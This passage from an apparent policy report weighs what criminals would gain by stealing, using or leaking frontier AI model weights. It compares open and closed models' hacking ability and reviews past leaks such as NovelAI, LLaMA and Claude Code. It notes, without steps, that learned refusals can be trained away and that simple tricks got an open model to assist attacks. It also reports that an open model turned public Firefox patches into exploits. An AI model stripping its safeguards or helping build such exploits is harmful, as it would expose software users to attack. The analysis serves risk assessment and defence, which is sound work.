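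| Estimate | What it compares | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General ability | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
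| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Positive Technologies, December 2026 | Hacking | 5 to 13 months |

Five or six months is a fair middle estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. These figures compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Developers finish models well before they release them, and hold some back, so a thief who took an unreleased model would have a longer lead.

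A thief would benefit from at most part of the gap between frontier and open models, because the gap is measured from the frontier model's release and stealing the weights takes time. FulcrumSec says it spent two and a half months inside Novo Nordisk, and getting a stolen model to run could take a few more weeks. A group with a working copy three months after release would have a three-month advantage if open models are six months behind, and none if they are three months behind.

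### What a private copy would add

Stolen weights would free a criminal from refusals, bans and logs. The developer's filters for prompts and answers are usually separate programs, which a thief doesn't have to run. The refusals learned in training are part of the weights, but a thief can remove most of them with a little further training on examples of the model complying. Training a model with trillions of parameters takes more hardware than running it, so this would add to the cost.

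Open-weight models offer the same freedom today. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple tricks got GLM-5.3 to help with attacks between 64% and 100% of the time. The same tricks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found open models' safeguards easy to bypass, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI noted that these models are much cheaper to run, too.

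| | Stolen or resold account | Open-weight model | Stolen frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | The newest public models, unless the seller swaps them | Several months behind | The newest model at the time of the theft, then ageing |
| Refusals | Yes, though tricks sometimes work | Easy to remove | Removable with further training |
| Bans | Frequent, but some sellers replace accounts | None | None |
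| Who can read the prompts | The developer, and often the reseller | Nobody, on the group's own machines | Nobody, on the group's own machines |
| Cost | From a few dollars a month | Rented chips, or a cheap hosting service | Rented chips, plus the theft |

Only stolen frontier weights give a criminal group both the newest abilities and complete privacy, so their value depends on how much the group needs both at once.

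Criminals would gain some privacy by running stolen weights themselves. The operators of the attack program that Symantec caught sent their whole plan to a decoy, which could not have happened if they had run their own model. But GLM-5.3 on a rented server would have kept the plan private too. Stolen accounts also give some cover, because investigators who trace an attack to one find the account's real owner first. Okta warns in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that this makes the true source far harder to find.

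If a typical gang did have a three-month advantage, it would spend about $190,000 on chips to run a model the size of Kimi K3 over that time. One extra ransom at Coveware's median of $400,000 would more than cover that, but only about one victim in five pays. The gang would therefore need around five extra successful attacks that it could not have made with an open model or a $60 account. Most intrusions start with a tricked help desk or a stolen password, and a somewhat better model would not produce many more of those. For such a gang, the value of using the weights itself (U in the ledger) is probably close to zero, and may be negative.

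### Who would gain most

Closed models' lead over open ones is largest in turning a flaw into a working attack. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own results. On a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

An open model can already build working attacks from published security fixes. When a software maker publishes a fix in its code days before users receive the update, anyone who reads the fix can work out the flaw and attack users during this "patch gap". *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave the open model GLM-5.3 the published Firefox fixes and up to 48 hours. For all six versions released between 17 September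 and 26 October, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer. On the most recent versions, it also had to use a second flaw that nobody had published. Each attack cost about $1,000, although the whole project cost more than $100,000. None of the services that ran GLM-5.3 refused, though the researchers had described the task as a security exercise.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the team had spent about $100,000. The researchers don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. But the failure suggests that a frontier model would help a criminal most against well-defended software that open models can't yet break.

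Developers also restrict access to their best hacking models, so criminals can't easily buy access. In November, OpenAI announced GPT‑6 Cyber, a model that finds flaws and confirms that they can be exploited. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that only authorised security researchers can use it. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models similarly, though outsiders got around the limits for about two weeks in April.

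The groups with the most to gain are therefore those that look for unknown flaws or depend on them. Cl0p is the clearest example among extortion groups, because each of its mass thefts starts from a previously unknown flaw. A group like this could use a stolen model to find flaws to exploit itself or sell to brokers such as Operation Zero. In an invented example, if the model found two extra flaws worth $500,000 each before open models caught up, the group would be about $800,000 ahead after paying for chips. It could also demand a ransom.

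Two things reduce that figure. Defenders had the same models first and, according to Fasano and colleagues, used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The remaining flaws are presumably harder to find, at least in software whose owners have fixed what the model found. Also, few extortion groups have people who can check a model's results and build them into a reliable attack, although better models will reduce the need for such people.

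The value of stolen weights would rise if developers released fewer of their strongest models, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs. It would fall if open models caught up at building exploits. A criminal might have good reason to steal a model if they need a particular flaw this month, but has little reason to if they can wait six months.

### The claimed market in stolen weights

The published evidence shows a mature criminal market in access to models. Google, Symantec, Okta and SOCRadar have documented people selling or using logins, API keys, promotional credits, forwarded requests and hijacked servers, and Positive Technologies found relabelled open models. None of them describes anyone selling the weights of a closed frontier model, although some notes from the security industry describe a mature criminal market in stolen weights.

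Loose wording may explain part of the confusion between copying a model and using it without permission. Symantec's researchers wrote that "the stolen model does not simply answer questions", but they meant a model that attackers were using on somebody else's server without copying it. Headlines about stolen AI blur the same distinction. An intruder on such a server could sometimes copy the weights too, but companies that run their own models mostly use open-weight ones, which anyone can already download, or narrow models trained on their own data.

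The trade in access looks like a working market, with competing sellers, known prices, discounts and guarantees. Far fewer offers to sell stolen AI assets are publicly known. FulcrumSec ended up giving Novo Nordisk's models away, and TeamPCP's package of Mistral's code was too small to contain a large model. Private sales of weights may have gone unnoticed, but a mature market is unlikely without a regular supply, and no theft of a frontier developer's weights has been publicly confirmed.

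A developer could probably tell a service running on stolen weights from one reselling stolen access. Sellers of stolen access lose their service when the developer closes the accounts behind it, at least until they find new ones. If a service kept giving a closed model's answers after the developer had cut off every account it could find, and never refused a request, that would be strong evidence that the seller had the weights.

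## Would a group publish weights for attention or disruption?

A group that had failed to collect a ransom or find a buyer would probably publish the weights, since that requires only somewhere to put the files. Of the nine thefts of code or AI models described so far, from the 2021 theft from CD Projekt to the 2026 theft from Mistral, seven led to at least part of the material becoming public. That count leaves out companies that quietly paid, so it somewhat overstates the odds of publication.

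### Reasons to give the files away

Some publication is still about money because, as FulcrumSec argued, carrying out the threat makes the next victim likelier to pay.

Status is probably the stronger motive for the loose English-speaking groups. A secret sale earns no credit among other hackers, but publishing a frontier model's weights would, and rivals couldn't dismiss the leak as fake because anyone with enough chips could run the model. Lapsus$ let its Telegram followers help choose whose data to release next, which makes much more sense as a way to keep an audience than as a way to earn money.

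Other hackers publish stolen data to hurt someone. The message that came with the GTA V code suggested that the leak was revenge for Arion Kurtaj's sentence, and a group that felt an AI developer had negotiated in bad faith might publish out of spite.

A group that thinks a few companies shouldn't control the strongest models could call publishing the weights a public service, much as Lapsus$ demanded that Nvidia open-source its drivers. But a group that opposes AI altogether would have little reason to give everyone a working model, and would do better to leak documents that embarrass the developer.

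### NovelAI's image model

The closest precedent for a leak of frontier weights is the 2022 NovelAI breach, in which outsiders stole and gave away an image model that the company sold only as a service. NovelAI opened its image generator, which drew anime-style pictures from keywords, on 3 October 2022 and charged $10 to $25 a month for it. Three days later hackers released the model and its training code through a file-sharing link, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023). No ransom demand is known.

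Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, spent the autumn trying to get copies of the leaked files taken down. On 30 November it asked GitHub to remove a repository that linked to the files and contained some of its server code (Anlatan, 2022). It had caught the same user distributing its model once before. The notice also listed 23 copies of the repository that other people had made. Judging by its name, the repository offered a version for graphics cards with little memory, so hobbyists had already adapted the model to cheaper machines.

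Hobbyists also merged the model into others. Merging averages the weights of two models with the same design, number by number, and needs no training. In a discussion headed *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, the maker of a later image model said that one of the models merged into it might have contained the leaked weights, but couldn't confirm this because they had forgotten which models they used. It is hard to write a takedown notice for a file whose origins are this uncertain.

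Zhang and colleagues used the leak to measure how a free model affects a market. Chinese artists and their customers had little access to foreign image generators before October 2022, and the leaked model spread quickly on Chinese social media with instructions for using it. The researchers analyzed 197,068 orders from Mihuashi, a site where customers commission drawings, and compared full-length character portraits, which the model drew well, with wallpapers, which it didn't. They report that the leak cut the average price of portraits by 64%, and raised the number of orders by 121% and revenue by 56%.

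Those percentages can't all be right, because 121% more orders at prices 64% lower would bring in less money. The study seems to report changes in logarithms as percentages. Converted correctly, the results are a price fall of about 47%, about 235% more orders and about 76% more revenue. The study also compares only two kinds of drawing, and Stable Diffusion, which NovelAI's model was built on, was already free, so the leak may not have caused all of the change. The direction of the changes is still believable. Most of the growth came from cheap personal orders, and artists who had joined the site before the leak won 97% of the later orders.

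NovelAI survived the leak of its image model and, according to its *Image Generation Models*, now sells a fifth generation, trained for 268,000 hours on B200 chips. That training would cost about $2.6 million at late November's rental price. NovelAI published the weights of its oldest anime model itself, for research and personal use. But the leaked model was a modest addition to a free one, whereas a leak from a frontier developer would release the result of a far more expensive training run.

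### Meta's LLaMA

Meta began offering LLaMA, a family of language models, to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. A week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Nobody demanded a ransom. The leak came from either an approved researcher or someone who had got around the approval process. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes Meta as saying that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

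CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful language model the public could download at the time. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", with a model still fairly closed to ordinary people but open to anyone malicious who went looking for it.

Meta sent takedown requests, and GitHub took at least one copy offline. But Meta said it would not give up its open research practices (Fortune, 2023), and it has since published the weights of many models itself, including Muse Spark Open this October.

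In a June 2023 letter to Meta (US Senate, 2023), US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained about the LLaMA leak. They said LLaMA would write a note in which someone poses as a son who needs money, while ChatGPT refused. They also pointed to people using LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a 4chan user turned the model into a chatbot that others prompted into hate speech, though he said he had downloaded it legitimately. These are small harms, and better open models soon replaced LLaMA, so it is hard to say how much crime the leak itself caused. Leaking a model that can find software flaws could do more harm.

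### Claude Code and Suno

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's source by leaving a debugging file in an update to the tool. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 source files on Anthropic's own cloud storage. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, noticed it, and people copied the code across GitHub within hours.

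The number of copies is less certain than the headlines suggest. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed. But according to Jenkins (2026), *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, many of the 8,100 repositories GitHub disabled were legitimate copies of material Anthropic had published on purpose. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies of it.

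The takedowns also missed the most important version, Claw-Code. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, made it overnight by using OpenAI's coding tool to rewrite the core of the program in another language. It collected 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still there at the end of April. Nobody has tested in court whether it infringes Anthropic's copyright, and Jenkins doubts that copyright fully protects the original, about 90% of which Claude reportedly wrote.

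The Decoder wrote that the leak came at a bad time for Anthropic, which was planning to go public at a valuation of $380 billion. Anthropic went public in November at several times that valuation. Investors evidently cared more about the models than about the program around them, so there is some reason to expect a worse reaction if the models leaked.

The hacker who broke into Suno, an AI music generator, chose a different kind of publicity and gave source code to journalists at 404 Media. *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* describes the code, which included notes on the music Suno had collected for training. The datasets in one file total about 380,000 hours of audio. Record companies were already suing Suno over its training data, and the code confirmed their claim that it had taken songs from YouTube.

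The hacker, who uses the name ellie.191, got in through one employee, using a worm that collects passwords for GitHub and cloud services. The hacker claimed no particular motive, though the case offered a good cause to anyone looking for one, and said "I like to hack anything and everything", according to Slashdot's summary of the report.

Giving the material to journalists did not protect the people whose details were stolen. Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), an entry on a site that tells people when their details have leaked, dates the breach to November 2025. It counts more than 55 million email addresses in the stolen data, along with tens of thousands of payment records, some with home addresses. The public learned of the breach eight months after it happened.

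Weights would also be a poor choice for a hacker who wanted to expose an AI developer. Nobody can read them, and unlike Suno's code, they don't reveal where the training data came from.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

People who leak large files usually use a torrent, as the LLaMA leaker did. Each downloader also shares the file with others, so the developer has no central server to shut down. GitHub and Google can remove links, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

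Developers have one chance to stop the spread, while the first uploader is still sending out a complete copy. Nobody else has a working model until that finishes, which takes several hours for files the size of Kimi K3's, even on a fast connection. A developer that spotted the post at once and reached the right hosting company could cut off the upload part-way. Claude Code's source was in a file of about 60 megabytes, too small to leave time for this. A careful group could remove that chance by putting copies on several servers before announcing anything.

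Altered copies of the weights are harder to find. Anyone can store the weights with fewer bits, train them a little further or merge them with a similar model, and the new file will no longer match the original exactly. The developer could still recognise its model by comparing the numbers, but only after finding the file. The developer's legal protection may also weaken, because weights that everybody can download may no longer count as a trade secret.

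A developer also cannot fix the published copies when someone discovers a dangerous use. When LLaMA leaked in 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that models have "broadly unknown capabilities", so each widely shared one adds another chance of such a discovery.

If a leaked model was already on sale, the danger from the leak shrinks within months as open-weight models catch up, even though the files stay available. A leak of a model that the developer had decided never to release could matter for much longer.

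### Who could run one

LLaMA spread partly because it was small. This table compares it with two recent open-weight models.

| Model | Size of files | What it takes to run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 26 GB at 16 bits | A laptop; Simon Willison used a MacBook with 64 GB of memory |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 130 GB at 16 bits | One data-centre chip, with the weights compressed |
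| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion | About 0.4 TB at 4 bits | A very powerful desktop computer |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB as published | At least eight recent data-centre chips, about $87 an hour to rent |

A leaked model the size of Kimi K3 would be too expensive for a hobbyist to try out casually. But renting the chips at $87 an hour comes to about $700 for a working day, plus storage, which a university laboratory, a small company, a successful fraudster or any government could afford. A group searching for software flaws could rent them for only a week.

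If the weights were published, thousands of skilled volunteers would also work out how to run an unfamiliar design, while a gang with a private copy would have to do so alone. LLaMA's users had their versions running on ordinary hardware within weeks. A host in a country that ignored the developer's complaints could then spread the cost over many customers and offer the model far more cheaply than a gang with two servers could.

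### What might hold a group back

Publishing the weights would bring far more police attention than an ordinary leak. A theft of customer records is one case among thousands, but publishing a model that its developer had called too dangerous to release would draw in intelligence agencies from several countries. That should matter a great deal to organised crews, whose income depends on being left alone. Russia's raid on REvil showed them that a government can stop tolerating such groups when it suits its interests. The attention would matter less to people like Kurtaj, who broke into Rockstar even after police had arrested several members of Lapsus$.

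The prospect of losing a ransom or sale is a stronger restraint on publishing, but it lasts only while talks continue. Once the developer has refused and buyers have stopped responding, the group has little left to lose by publishing, and the weights will attract less attention with each new model. A group could also publish all but one piece of the files to get attention while keeping something to bargain with, although skilled volunteers might manage to make up for the missing piece.

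A loose group with a complete copy of the weights and no deal would publish them within a year perhaps 60% of the time. An organised crew would do so perhaps 30% of the time, because it has more to lose and an intelligence service may be telling it to keep quiet.

Some groups promise to avoid certain kinds of harm, but these promises deserve little trust when it comes to weights. FulcrumSec may have been sincere about reducing harm when it held back patients' records, but it still gave the AI models away. Its limits covered harm to people it could identify, and nobody can identify in advance the people a general-purpose model will harm. A thief who believed in open AI might not consider publishing weights harmful.

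Thieves share their files, so even a sincere promise not to leak the weights doesn't bind everyone who has a copy. If five people each have a copy and each independently has a 10% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it that year is about 41%.
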